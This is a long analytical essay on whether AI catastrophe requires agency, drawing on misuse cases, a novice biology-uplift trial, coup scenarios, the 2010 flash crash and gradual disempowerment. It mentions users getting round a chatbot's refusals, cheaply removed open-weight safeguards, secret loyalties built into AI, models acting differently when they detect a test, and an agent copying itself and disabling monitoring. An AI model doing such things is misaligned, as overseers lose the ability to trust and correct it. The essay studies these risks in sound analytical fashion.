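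The systems in these examples are all agents to some degree, so the examples don't show that a system without agency can cause a catastrophe. A system that breaks into a foreign ministry on request, and tries another way in when the first one fails, is an agent no matter who chose the target. Even Stuxnet, which spread between computers by itself, was an agent in roughly the sense that a thermostat is. The examples do suggest that a dangerous system doesn't need long-range plans of its own. Testing whether it needs to be an agent at all requires looking at systems that are only tools, and the best-known cases are in chemistry and biology.

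### A drug-design model turned towards toxicity

Spiez Laboratory, a Swiss government institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, runs a conference every two years on how new science might affect the treaties that ban such weapons. For the 2021 meeting, it invited the American company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals to discuss how AI for drug discovery could be misused. The company's researchers had never considered the question, according to *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, a 2022 paper by its chief executive, Ekins, with Fabio Urbina, Filippa Lentzos and Cédric Invernizzi.

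The company had a model that proposes new molecules and normally avoids those it predicts to be toxic. As an exercise, the researchers made it favour toxicity instead. In less than six hours it proposed 40,000 molecules that met their threshold. Some were known chemical warfare agents, and others were new molecules predicted to be more toxic than any publicly known agent. The researchers left details out of their paper, and the journal's editor and reviewers removed more.

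Switching the model from searching for medicines to searching for poisons did not make it more of an agent. The researchers chose what it searched for, so removing goals from the model could not have made it safe.

However, a list of molecules is still a long way from a weapon. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a later review, points out that nobody made or tested any of them, so the experiment shows how easily people can redirect such a model, but not how toxic its proposals are. In *Security challenges by AI-assisted protein design*, an expert named Kosal says that turning a predicted molecule into a weapon takes sophisticated chemistry and engineering, suitable materials, and the skill to handle the product safely. This is difficult with known chemicals and harder with new, unstudied ones. Kosal thinks such models might help an extremely motivated group, such as a sophisticated state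 programme.

Brackmann, Gemünden and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective*, describe the study as a wake-up call but make a similar point, that anyone who wanted a chemical weapon would find it easier to make a known one than a new one. The model would therefore have been little help to most attackers.

### Tools for designing biology

Most discussion of catastrophic misuse concerns biology because a virus can spread from person to person, while a chemical harms only the people it reaches. Biological AI models learn from data such as genetic sequences and protein structures instead of ordinary text. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* explains that these models let researchers replace some laboratory trial and error with prediction, and that the same model can help them develop a treatment or make a virus more dangerous.

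These tools are improving and multiplying. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that in August 2026, Stanford University and the Arc Institute announced that AI had helped compose complete, working genomes. Sixteen of the designs became viruses that infected and killed bacteria. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a count of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries, with almost as many released in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years. In that count, a tool's potential for misuse did not correlate with how easy it was to obtain, so developers do not seem to have controlled the riskier tools more tightly.

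Somebody still has to physically make what an AI system designs, which gives others a chance to stop them. Companies that make DNA to order can check their customers and the sequences they ask for. *BioFirewall* (2026) describes a 2025 study in which researchers found a weakness in this screening and helped four companies patch it. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) describes how screening in the United States has been moving from voluntary practice towards law, with parallel efforts in the United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand.

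In November 2026 the US government issued a policy that requires federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, from approved suppliers. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, reports that the policy will take effect in stages over 340 days, and that biosecurity experts called it an important step despite its limits. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* urges Congress to extend the requirement beyond federally funded science.

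Screening is one of four lines of defence in RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), an interview with the molecular biologist Steph Guerra. The others are controlling access to dangerous information, detecting misuse early, and responding to attacks and tracing who was behind them. Guerra says that getting information from a model is one small step, because an attacker would still have to obtain materials, build and test a biological agent, turn it into a weapon and release it.

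Suppose, with invented figures, that an attacker must get past four barriers, and each stops nine in ten of the people who reach it. One attempt in 10,000 then succeeds. A tool that removed one barrier would raise this to one in 1,000, and a tool that removed three would raise it to one in ten. Whether AI is dangerous in an attacker's hands therefore depends on how many barriers it lowers and by how much.

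Safeguards built into a model work only if nobody removes them. Guerra's team tested several open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, and found that they were about as capable as the leading models and that their safeguards were cheap and easy to remove. Scientist AI would also depend on such safeguards, because the argument for its safety does not cover misuse.

### A trial with novices

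The largest public experiment on whether language models help beginners in a biology laboratory found little benefit. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together model the work of producing a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading language models of the time, without the models' usual safety filters, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each participant was in.

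The main measure was the share of participants who completed all three of the central tasks.

| | With language models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' assumption when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Forecast by experts and superforecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The result is very uncertain because it comes from only nine successes, four with the models and five without. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate with the models runs from about a quarter of the rate without them to 2.6 times that rate. Hong and colleagues calculate that if the models had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it.

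Other measures suggest a modest benefit. Participants with language models did better at growing cells (69% succeeded, against 55%), though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. They also had higher completion rates on 21 of the 22 tracked steps. After seeing the results, the researchers chose a statistical model that combined all five tasks. It estimated that access to a language model makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

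One explanation for why the models didn't help more is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people pick up by doing and watching. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, which fits this explanation. But the models also gave bad advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reanalysed one task in which participants had to choose the right materials before starting work at the bench. The original analysis credited 56 participants in the language model group with the right choice. Only 12 of them went on to finish, which made a lack of manual skill look like the main obstacle.

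Rodriguez and colleagues checked the participants' notebooks and found that only 29 had used materials and a method that could have worked. Of those 29, 41% succeeded. They may have been the more able participants, so the others might not have done as well even with better advice. Rodriguez and colleagues say that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, and that the 2025 models handled badly written questions much worse than the newer ones do. A new trial could therefore find a larger benefit, but this is untested.

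*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026), by scientists at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, argues more generally that people rely too much on attackers' inexperience. The trial gives this view some support, because more than half of the internet-only group learned to grow cells, which Hong and colleagues had expected beginners to find difficult. But the trial may also overstate what beginners could do, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory, did not have to obtain materials secretly, and worked on separate and partly simplified tasks. Even those who succeeded were nowhere near having a weapon.

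According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. This is consistent with the trial, because the companies' tests did not establish that the models would give such help, and the trial was also too small to rule it out.

Trained scientists may be a greater concern than novices. Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*, which relays a report by The Guardian, quotes Filippa Lentzos, who co-wrote the toxicity study, as saying that AI can amplify the expertise of organisations that already have laboratories and trained scientists. Experts quoted in the report regard this as the more immediate risk. In September 2026 Anthropic reported five cases in which researchers had tried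 to use its chatbot Claude for potentially dangerous work with viruses or toxins. Some of them found ways around its restrictions after it refused. The researchers' intentions are unclear, since legitimate laboratories do similar work to prepare for pandemics. The trial provides almost no evidence about such researchers.

### Would an agent be a better accomplice?

The novices in the trial had to know what to ask, notice when an answer was wrong and decide what to do next. An AI agent could take over some of this by checking its own work and continuing when a step failed. Hong and colleagues warn that their estimates may not hold for models with extra scaffolding or laboratory automation. If agents require less skill from their users, then making a system more agentic raises the risk from both misuse and unintended goals.

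Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* finds no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological weapons project by itself. The more immediate danger, it argues, is that AI makes such work faster, cheaper and easier for people who already want to do it. An AI tool without agency can also do this, though probably to a lesser degree, so removing agency reduces this danger without eliminating it.

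Agency matters more when someone wants to use AI to seize power. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) observes that even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. It describes three ways in which AI much more capable than today's could remove this check:

- A leader replaces people with AI systems that are loyal only to that leader.
- Somebody builds a secret loyalty into AI systems that a government or army later adopts.
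- A few people gain exclusive access to AI that outperforms the best human experts at strategy, hacking and designing weapons.

In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army buys robot soldiers during a crisis, and its suppliers train them to follow both the law and the head of state without specifying which takes priority. Some of the robots might then obey an illegal order that human soldiers would have refused. Making AI do what people intend would not prevent this, because those people could be one person and a few allies. Forethought recommends, among other measures, that armies buy AI from several suppliers and that no single person direct enough military AI to stage a coup.

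This is a good argument against trusting an agent merely because it is obedient, but it is much weaker against trusting non-agents, because robot soldiers and automated officials are agents. A would-be dictator whose AI could only answer questions would still need people to carry out the answers, and those people could refuse. The third route could begin with tools, since a weapon design or a clever strategy is useful to somebody who already has followers. But a ban on agentic AI would probably make coups of this kind much harder, because the followers would remain as a check.

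### Is the person part of the agent?

A defender of the claim that catastrophe requires an agent can argue that misuse always involves one. A terrorist using a design tool has a goal, makes a plan and carries it out, so the agent is the person rather than the machine.

This is true, but a claim that counts the users is no help in judging an AI system. A developer can examine whether a design tool pursues goals, but cannot examine everyone who might ever use it. (Whether a company or a state can also count as an agent matters more for harms that nobody intends.)

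Defenders of the misuse argument add that it matters in practice whether the agency lies in a person or in the AI system. Laws, police and limits on access can work against people, whereas preventing an AI system from acquiring a dangerous goal is largely a technical problem. A person who directs a system has to communicate with it and obtain resources, which may leave traces. There is also a limit to how many systems one person can direct at once, which doesn't apply to autonomous systems. These differences show that misuse needs its own remedies. They also suggest that a non-agent that someone misuses is often easier to stop than an equally capable agent with a bad goal, which supports the weaker claim that less agency makes a catastrophe less likely.

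Another reply is that powerful technologies have always been dangerous in the wrong hands. AI differs from earlier technologies because it is useful for many kinds of harm and costs almost nothing to copy once it exists. But even if AI were no different, the reply wouldn't support the claim that non-agents are safe, because those earlier technologies are dangerous and aren't agents either.

Even if very few users attempt misuse, a widely used product may face it routinely. Very few people want to commit mass murder, so ordinary use of a non-agentic system might be safe, and the claim might hold as a default with misuse as a rare exception. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. If one in a million wanted to cause mass casualties, that would be 700 people. Most would probably fail, for the reasons Guerra gives,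 but a developer who releases a system that widely should expect some users to try.

### Would humanity recover?

A catastrophe need not be permanent, so misuse of non-agentic AI could lead to one even if humanity later recovered. Some people accept that misuse could be terrible but expect such a recovery. Their objection supports only the narrower claim that non-agentic AI cannot lead to an existential catastrophe.

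That narrower claim has some merit. A poison or a virus doesn't plan ways around the doctors trying to contain it, as a hostile AI agent might. The people who released it could try again, but others could try to find and arrest them.

Defenders of the misuse argument reply that some losses would be permanent. In the altered paperclip story, the owner takes power from everyone else and keeps it, so humanity loses control of its future even though one human still has control. Forethought similarly warns that the leaders of a coup could stay in power indefinitely by using AI systems to preserve and pursue their goals. Past dictators have died or lost their allies' support, but AI systems could replace those allies and keep pursuing a dictator's goals after the dictator dies.

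But systems that enforce a ruler's wishes for centuries are agents. A ruler with only tools would still grow old and depend on people, so without agents, misuse would probably have to cause extinction or an irreversible collapse to be existential. Neither the toxicity study nor the novice trial comes close to showing that a present-day tool could enable that, but they don't rule it out for a far more capable design tool. Such a tool's lack of goals would not restrain the person using it, so if it turned out to be safe, that would have to be because its designs were hard to make and spread, or because people had built defences.

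## Can catastrophe come from many systems when none of them seeks it?

Structural harm, unlike misuse, does not require anyone to intend harm. It can occur while every person and system does an ordinary job, because the damage comes from how those jobs interact. A stock-market crash in 2010 is a small but well-documented example.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

At 2:32 that afternoon, an American mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion. E-minis are contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. The company used a program that aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) quotes the regulators' account of what followed.

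High-frequency traders, whose programs trade much faster than people can, bought many of the contracts at first. About ten minutes later they began selling to reduce their holdings. The Economist's *What caused the flash crash* (2010) explains that the fund's program responded to the extra volume by selling faster. The high-frequency traders also traded contracts back and forth among themselves. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. The fund's program counted all these trades as volume, although they reflected very little real demand.

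A simplified model shows why the rule was risky. Suppose other trading is steady, and each contract the program sells is resold *m* times within the minute. Each sale then adds 1 + *m* contracts to the volume, which leads the program to sell a further 0.09 × (1 + *m*) contracts in the next minute. With five resales, the program's selling settles at about twice the rate it would reach with none. With more than about ten, each contract sold leads the program to sell more than one in the next minute, so its selling keeps growing.

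By 2:45 the E-mini had fallen 5.1%, and buy orders had shrunk to less than 1% of their level at the start of the day. Other traders bought the cheap contracts and sold the matching shares, which spread the fall to the stock market. A safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Traders could still enter or cancel orders during the pause (IFM 2011). The price stabilised when trading resumed and rose 6.4% over the next 23 minutes. Some shares kept falling for longer, but most prices were back to normal by 3:08.

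Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse. The loop between the fund's program and the other traders did not require anyone to want a crash, though bad intentions may have played some part. Encyclopedia.pub reports that in 2015 US prosecutors charged a trader, Navinder Sarao, with fraud and market manipulation, partly over thousands of E-mini orders he had placed just before the crash.

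The trading programs were very narrow agents, so this is an example of harm that no agent sought rather than harm without agents. Unlike the agents that worked together against Hugging Face, they had no shared plan. The harm was also brief, and Kirilenko and colleagues think such crashes probably do little to stop markets from allocating resources. Trading recovered quickly partly because one exchange could halt it, whereas nobody can halt a whole economy that way.

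### Many small shocks

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Atoosa Kasirzadeh considers what would happen if AI kept causing disruptions that each left institutions a little weaker. In an "accumulative" catastrophe, unlike a "decisive" one, smaller harms build up until society collapses after a shock it could once have survived. She compares this to climate change, in which each emission seems minor.

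Kasirzadeh's illustration is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake videos have made rational public debate almost impossible, and networks of hacked household devices attack power grids. Governments have expanded surveillance so far that people censor themselves. Most of these harms have smaller precedents. It is conjecture that they would combine into a collapse from which humanity could never recover, and Kasirzadeh presents the story as a thought experiment rather than a forecast. The story is also only partly structural, since its hackers and bioterrorists intend harm.

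### Institutions that no longer need people

People could also lose control without any collapse, perhaps during an economic boom. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that institutions serve people partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions need people's work and cooperation. That need is easy to overlook because every state and economy so far has had it. If AI systems did the work instead, people would have less influence in both ways.

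| | Why it serves people now | What would change if AI did the work |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | Companies pay workers, who spend the money on things people want. | People would lose their main source of income, and companies would have less reason to sell to them. |
| Culture | Ideas spread through people, so ideas that ruin their followers tend to die out. | AI systems could create and spread ideas, including ones that ruin people. |
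| State | Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can refuse to cooperate. | Governments could live on taxes from AI companies and use machines as officials and police. |

There is good evidence that the economy now depends on people. Workers have received about 60% of US national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of it. The best evidence that states depend on their citizens comes from "rentier states", which rely largely on income from oil or similar sources and tend to be less answerable to their citizens. But Norway has plenty of oil and has remained a democracy, although it also taxes its citizens heavily. Even the least accountable oil states need human soldiers, so they offer no direct evidence about a state that needs almost nobody.

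The evidence on culture is weaker. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on a volatile personality called Sydney. Users and journalists wrote about it, their writing became training data, and a few lines of prompting could later produce similar behaviour in other companies' models. Kulveit and colleagues call this an early example of culture that spreads because machines reproduce it easily, but acknowledge that it did little harm.

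The largest assumption is that AI will replace human labour almost everywhere. Earlier machines took over particular tasks and left people other work to do. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could be different because it may come to outperform people at nearly all mental tasks, including any new ones, which is possible but still a forecast.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that if the economy stopped serving people, state intervention such as taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income would only shift the problem to the state. People would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them. Companies might also use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, as tobacco companies did for decades. Such influence is well documented, but nobody has measured whether the losses in the economy, culture and the state would reinforce one another strongly enough to become permanent.

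In the milder outcome, people live comfortably but have little say over what happens, which Kulveit and colleagues still consider an enormous loss of human potential. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until they cannot afford to live.

### Competition that nobody steers

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) tells a story about how competition could cause a catastrophe that no system seeks. Companies adopt software that recommends more profitable decisions, and managers find that it can manage their staff directly. Companies that don't adopt it fall behind. Soon, highly automated businesses in construction, materials and utilities form a "production web" that can operate without outside companies. Workers receive generous retirement packages and goods become very cheap, so harm is hard to prove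 in court. Eventually the companies use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need.

In another version, companies automate their engineers before their managers, and in a third, banks automate instead of being left behind, but the ending is the same. Critch compares such a process to a group walking to a restaurant, which keeps going even if one member wanders off and no matter who is in front.

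The story is least convincing near its end. An AI manager that really served a company's owners would hardly let them run out of oxygen. Owners might give up their checks on the software one by one to keep pace with rivals, each wishing everyone else would stop too. That could explain how they lost oversight, but not why they would fail to reach an agreement once their lives were in danger.

The competitive pressure to replace people also depends on how much it costs to keep them. Suppose, with invented figures, that companies without human oversight produce 1% of all output. They would reach half of the total in about 155 years if their output grew 3% a year relative to everyone else's, and in about 25 years if it grew 20%. Pressure to automate clearly exists, but the size of this growth advantage is unknown, and it greatly affects how long governments would have to respond.

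### Would people notice and correct course?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. describe societies that slide towards disaster without meaningful opposition. In their accounts, feedback loops only make matters worse, but Jedlička argues that real people interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back. Borrowing an image from the historian Alex Roland, Jedlička says a new technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it.

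Jedlička's criticism is slightly unfair. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries and describes citizens resisting surveillance, although governments respond by increasing it. Kulveit and colleagues propose several countermeasures and believe people can still intervene. But Jedlička is right that neither account establishes that resistance would usually fail.

Kulveit and colleagues expected this objection and answered that noticing the problem might not be enough to stop it. A company that kept its human staff could lose to one that replaced them with AI, and a country that restricted AI could fall behind its rivals. Governments with AI-run surveillance might also stop protests before they grew. This reply is strongest for a late stage, when people have lost most of the leverage that jobs, votes and money give them early on.

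The dispute therefore depends largely on whether people would recognise the danger early. Ordinary statistics might not help, since economic growth could look excellent throughout. Kulveit and colleagues suggest also tracking measures such as the share of major corporate decisions made by AI systems. Recognising the danger early wouldn't guarantee a good result. Jedlička argues that the expectation of very advanced AI could itself cause severe social conflict before any such system exists.

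### Does the argument need AI agents?

Kulveit and colleagues say that people could lose their influence without any "deliberate or even agentic action by AIs", because individuals and institutions follow their own incentives. Suppose a benefits office employs 1,000 caseworkers, and a predictor becomes so accurate that ten officials can replace them by signing off its assessments. The predictor has no goal and takes no action. But a government that wanted to treat claimants harshly would now need only ten people to cooperate instead of 1,000. Critch's story also begins with a tool that only makes recommendations.

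The later stages are harder to imagine without agents. As with a deliberate seizure of power, a state with only tools would still need people to act on the tools' answers. Power looms replaced workers without being agents, but replacing almost everyone would require systems that can cope with surprises, which makes them goal-directed to some degree. Agents would also speed up the process by taking over the work that tools leave to people.

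Non-agentic AI could therefore weaken people's influence considerably, but it probably couldn't make people unnecessary. An accumulative collapse depends less on agents, because fake videos, surveillance and faulty automated decisions can weaken institutions without them. Even where the argument depends on agents, none of them would have to seek power, plan far ahead or disobey its owner.

### Is a market or a state an agent?

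Perhaps the market or the state is itself an agent in these stories. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) offer a way to test this in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*. They define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and they allow that groups can have it as well as individuals. Governments and companies fit this description fairly well, since they can set a target, check the results and change their policies.

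Whether a market counts as an agent is more doubtful, because nobody sets a goal for the whole of it. The market was hardly pursuing the crash of 2010, especially as prices began to recover almost as soon as trading resumed. Competition in Critch's story looks more like an agent, because it leads to the same outcome by different routes. Critch thinks calling such processes agents would cause more confusion than it is worth. For readers who disagree, he suggests a loose definition, under which a process could count as an agent if it runs across several other agents and tends to continue when somebody interferes with one of them.

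If markets and states count as agents, these examples don't refute the claim that catastrophe requires an agent. But the claim is then no longer about the AI system, just as it isn't when the terrorist counts as the agent in cases of misuse. A developer could show that its management software had no goals, and companies could still use it in ways that gradually pushed people out. People use nearly every AI product within some market and under some state, so an agent of this kind would almost always be present, and the software's own lack of agency would be no evidence of safety.

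Most of the remedies would also be outside the software. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) recommends managing how AI enters society and making sure people's economic needs are met. Kulveit and colleagues suggest taxing AI revenue and requiring human oversight of critical decisions. They warn that such measures mean giving up some of AI's economic benefits, so countries will be tempted to avoid them unless others adopt them too.

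## Which property carries the risk, if any single one does?

Agency alone is a poor guide to danger. A thermostat is a harmless agent, and management software that isn't an agent could still help push people out of an economy. Several researchers have tried to identify the dangerous property more precisely, and most of them combine agency with other properties.

### Accounts that keep agency as an ingredient

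Matteucci and colleagues think that Property X, their cluster of agent-like characteristics, is dangerous partly because of instrumental convergence. They also worry that power-seeking could reinforce itself. A system that gains power becomes more capable and so models the world better, which may help it find more ways to gain power.

They rated AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein structures, "none/low" because it has no agency, does no long-term planning and works in one narrow domain. Facial recognition and Tesla's self-driving software got the same rating. Gato's "high" rating doesn't mean they considered it dangerous, since they worry about Property X mainly in systems that are also highly capable.

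Matteucci and colleagues admit that Property X has no agreed definition and that nobody can yet measure it directly. They expect experts to give similar ratings anyway, and think a vague concept is good enough to start making policy with. A bigger problem is that a low rating is no evidence of safety. To limit the paper's scope, they reasonably exclude systems low in Property X, but some of these could be hazardous in the wrong setting. Facial recognition, for example, could help an oppressive government find its opponents, and they list oppressive governments among the operators who make AI riskier.

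Bengio and colleagues think loss of control requires affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence together. They call a system goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal, as a chess program prefers winning to losing. A classifier trained only to fit its data has no such preference, but one that artificially gives one class twice the weight of another does. By this standard, a cancer-screening program is goal-directed if its designers make a missed tumour count for more than a false alarm, which is a sensible design choice. Goal-directedness is therefore very common, and it separates dangerous systems from harmless ones only when combined with the other two properties.

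They add that a system needs a persistent state to keep track of its goal, which gives developers something fairly concrete to remove. But a scaffold can store the goal outside the model, so developers would also have to check the surrounding software.

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) also names three properties, though not quite the same ones. He locates the danger where high autonomy, generality and intelligence overlap. He argues that this combination makes people much more effective than existing software, and that it would allow AI systems to replace them wholesale. He would count a system with only one or two of the properties as a tool, as long as its developers made it controllable enough for its level of ability. His tools include some "competent but narrow and controllable agents", so he doesn't object to agency as such. He would make developers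 strictly liable for harm from systems that combine all three properties, even if the developers had been careful, and would shield developers of more limited systems from that rule.

Aguirre accepts that powerful tools would be disruptive, but he considers their risks governable, like those of other powerful technologies. This is the weakest part of his account. A design tool that was superhuman at biology but useless at everything else would have neither generality nor autonomy, yet people disagree about whether governments could control its use. The boundary between tools and autonomous systems is also easy to cross, since a scaffold can make a general language model autonomous.

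Each of these accounts describes a system by itself, but how much a system can do also depends on the other agents around it. *Defining dangerous AI* (2025), an article in *AI and Ethics*, addresses this with a formal model of "power-intelligence", an agent's capacity to exert influence across a class of similar environments that contain other agents. The article calls an AI system dangerous if it has a lot of power-intelligence and its relations with other agents might give it an incentive to harm them. Those relations include competition, dependence and complementarity. An AI system that needs people to run its power stations has a reason to keep those people alive, whereas one that competes with people for land may not.

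A related proposal, *Not all capabilities will be created equal*, uses the term "situated strategic power". An AI system that is bad at physically solving a Rubik's Cube could pay or persuade a person to solve it, so a system could be extremely dangerous without matching people at everything.

This approach fits Tarsney's finding that circumstances largely determine whether seeking power makes sense for an agent. But circumstances change, so a safety rating based on power-intelligence would need regular revision. If robots learned to run the power stations, the system that depended on people would lose that reason to protect them, even if nobody had altered it. Power-intelligence also applies only to agents, so it can help sort dangerous agents from harmless ones but can't settle whether a non-agent is safe.

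### Accounts that start elsewhere

Optimisation power is how effectively a process finds options that score well on some measure. One way to measure it is to count how many times the process in effect halves the set of options. Finding the best of about a million options takes 20 halvings, or 20 bits. The process could be an agent choosing its next action or a drug-design model searching for molecules.

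The story about the paperclip program presents capability as the real source of danger. Nobody worked out DNA or nuclear physics as part of a plan to end humanity, and people came close to engineered viruses and nuclear war by getting very good at other things. In another example, an owner forbids the model from building agents and asks only for advice on running a paperclip factory. The model helps to invent self-replicating machines. They remain entirely under the owner's control, but anyone who sent them the wrong instructions could kill everyone.

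A commenter on the story replied that optimisation power and agency can't be independent under any reasonable definition of either. This is partly right. Goal-directed behaviour steers toward an outcome despite obstacles, which is a kind of optimisation, so a system with no optimisation power could hardly be an agent. But a route planner optimises without being an agent, so agency depends on optimisation power more than the reverse. The story's author also thinks agents are important, because people could more easily refrain from optimising for the wrong things if no agent were acting on the results.

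Another approach divides the problem into capability, meaning what a system can do, and propensity, meaning what it tends to do. A model can have either without the other, since it might be able to break into a bank but never try, or keep trying and fail. This division suits loss of control, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* classes as a malfunction. It also suggests testing for both properties, though both kinds of test have become less reliable. According to the same report, models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a model that behaves well in a test might behave differently afterwards.

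The line between capability and propensity is not always clear. Grey and Segerie list power-seeking as a dangerous capability, alongside deception and autonomous replication, although "seeking" sounds like a propensity. The distinction also fits misuse poorly, because when someone misuses a tool, the propensity to do harm belongs to the user.

Matteucci and colleagues borrow a broader scheme in which risk depends on hazard, exposure and vulnerability. An earthquake is a hazard, but it does little damage in an empty desert, where exposure is low, or in a city of earthquake-proof buildings, where vulnerability is low. With AI, the hazard is whatever makes the system itself dangerous, exposure depends on where and how widely people use it, and vulnerability depends on how well prepared they are. Under this scheme, a flawed agent need not be a threat. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023)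 says that an agent with an unintended goal is not necessarily a problem while people have enough power to prevent any harmful action it attempts.

Unlike an earthquake, a strategic agent could deliberately increase people's exposure to it by copying itself to more computers, and their vulnerability by switching off their monitoring. Somebody who estimated hazard, exposure and vulnerability separately, and assumed they would stay fixed, would underestimate the risk from such an agent.

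### Five test cases

The table applies each account to five cases: a chess engine, a highly capable agent that plans far ahead with a flawed goal, a forecast that changes what it predicts, a powerful design tool used by an attacker, and a chain of institutions that have automated most of their decisions. The top row gives a rough assessment of each case, and the other rows show whether it would count as dangerous under each account. These answers are interpretations, since the researchers did not rate these cases themselves.

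| | Chess engine | Capable long-horizon agent | Performative predictor | Misused design tool | Automated institutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment | Very little risk | Serious risk | Usually limited, occasionally severe | Possibly severe | Possibly severe, but slow |
| Property X with high capability | No | Yes | No | No | Only if the parts are strategic agents |
| Affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence | No | Yes | No | No | Perhaps, taken as a whole |
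| Autonomy, generality and intelligence | No | Yes | No | No | Only if they run on such systems |
| Power-intelligence with incentives to harm | No | Yes | No | No | Perhaps, if institutions count as agents |
| Optimisation power | Yes | Yes | Only if something selects forecasts for their effects | Yes | Partly, through competition |
| Capability and propensity | No | Yes | Only if a tendency to err counts | Not without counting the user | Not if each part works as intended |
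| Hazard, exposure and vulnerability | No | Yes | Yes, where people rely on it | Yes | Yes |

The accounts that include agency work well for the chess engine and the long-horizon agent, but they don't cover the risk from the misused design tool, because most of them are about AI systems that people can't control, and the attacker does control the tool. This gap would make them wrong only if someone used them to conclude that the tool is safe.

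Judging risk by optimisation power correctly classes the design tool as dangerous, but it also includes the chess engine, which searches extremely well among moves that can't hurt anybody. The obvious fix is to count only optimisation over things that matter outside the game, but then the risk depends on affordances and the setting of use as well as optimisation power.

The scheme of hazard, exposure and vulnerability fits every case, largely because almost anything can count as a hazard. This makes it a useful checklist for a regulator, but it does little to identify which property is dangerous. A developer checking a design tool for hazards would still need to know what to look for.

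The automated institutions are a difficult case for every account that examines one system at a time. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales 2025) describes a catastrophe in which several harms, such as disinformation and the concentration of wealth and power, make one another worse. Examining any one AI system might reveal none of this. One way to save the agency-based accounts is to apply them to the whole collection of systems. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report* lists "emergent agency" among the risk factors when many agents interact, meaning that a collection of agents can have new kinds of goals or capabilities. If automated institutions developed goals in this way, the collection might have Property X even though none of its members did. But the institutions might also do great harm without a common goal, just as the trading programs did harm on a small scale in 2010.

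### Agency as part of a combination

The philosopher John Mackie described a kind of cause that fits agency better than "necessary" or "sufficient" does. Suppose a short circuit sets fire to a house where there is something flammable nearby and nobody to put the fire out. Those conditions would not have caused this fire without the short circuit. But the short circuit was not sufficient, because the fire also needed those conditions, and it was not necessary, because a dropped cigarette could have burned the house down instead.

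Mackie called such a cause an INUS condition, an insufficient but non-redundant part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient. The University of Idaho's *INUS Analysis of Causation* gives a formal version. *A* is an INUS condition of a result *P* if there are some *X* and *Y* such that *P* occurs exactly when

(*A* and *X*) or *Y*,

while neither *A* nor *X* is sufficient for *P* by itself. In the example, *A* is the short circuit, *X* is the flammable material and the empty house, and *Y* covers all the other ways in which the house could burn down.

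An AI system's agency might lead to catastrophe only in combination with other conditions, such as great capability, access to the means of doing harm, training that went wrong, and defences too weak to stop the result. A system with agency but without those other conditions could be as simple as a thermostat. A system that met all the other conditions but lacked agency might give a lot of very bad advice, which people could eventually stop taking. Other routes to catastrophe need no AI agent, such as an attack planned by a person with a design tool.

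Mackie's term applies only if *Y* includes at least one way for an AI catastrophe to happen without an AI agent. Otherwise, agency would be a necessary condition. The dispute over non-agentic systems is therefore largely about what belongs in *Y*. For someone interested only in AI systems that take control for themselves, *Y* may well be empty, and Bengio and colleagues could be right that such a catastrophe requires goal-directedness. Counting misuse and structural harm as well would add to *Y*. Two people could agree about every case and still disagree about whether agency is necessary, because they have different catastrophes in mind.

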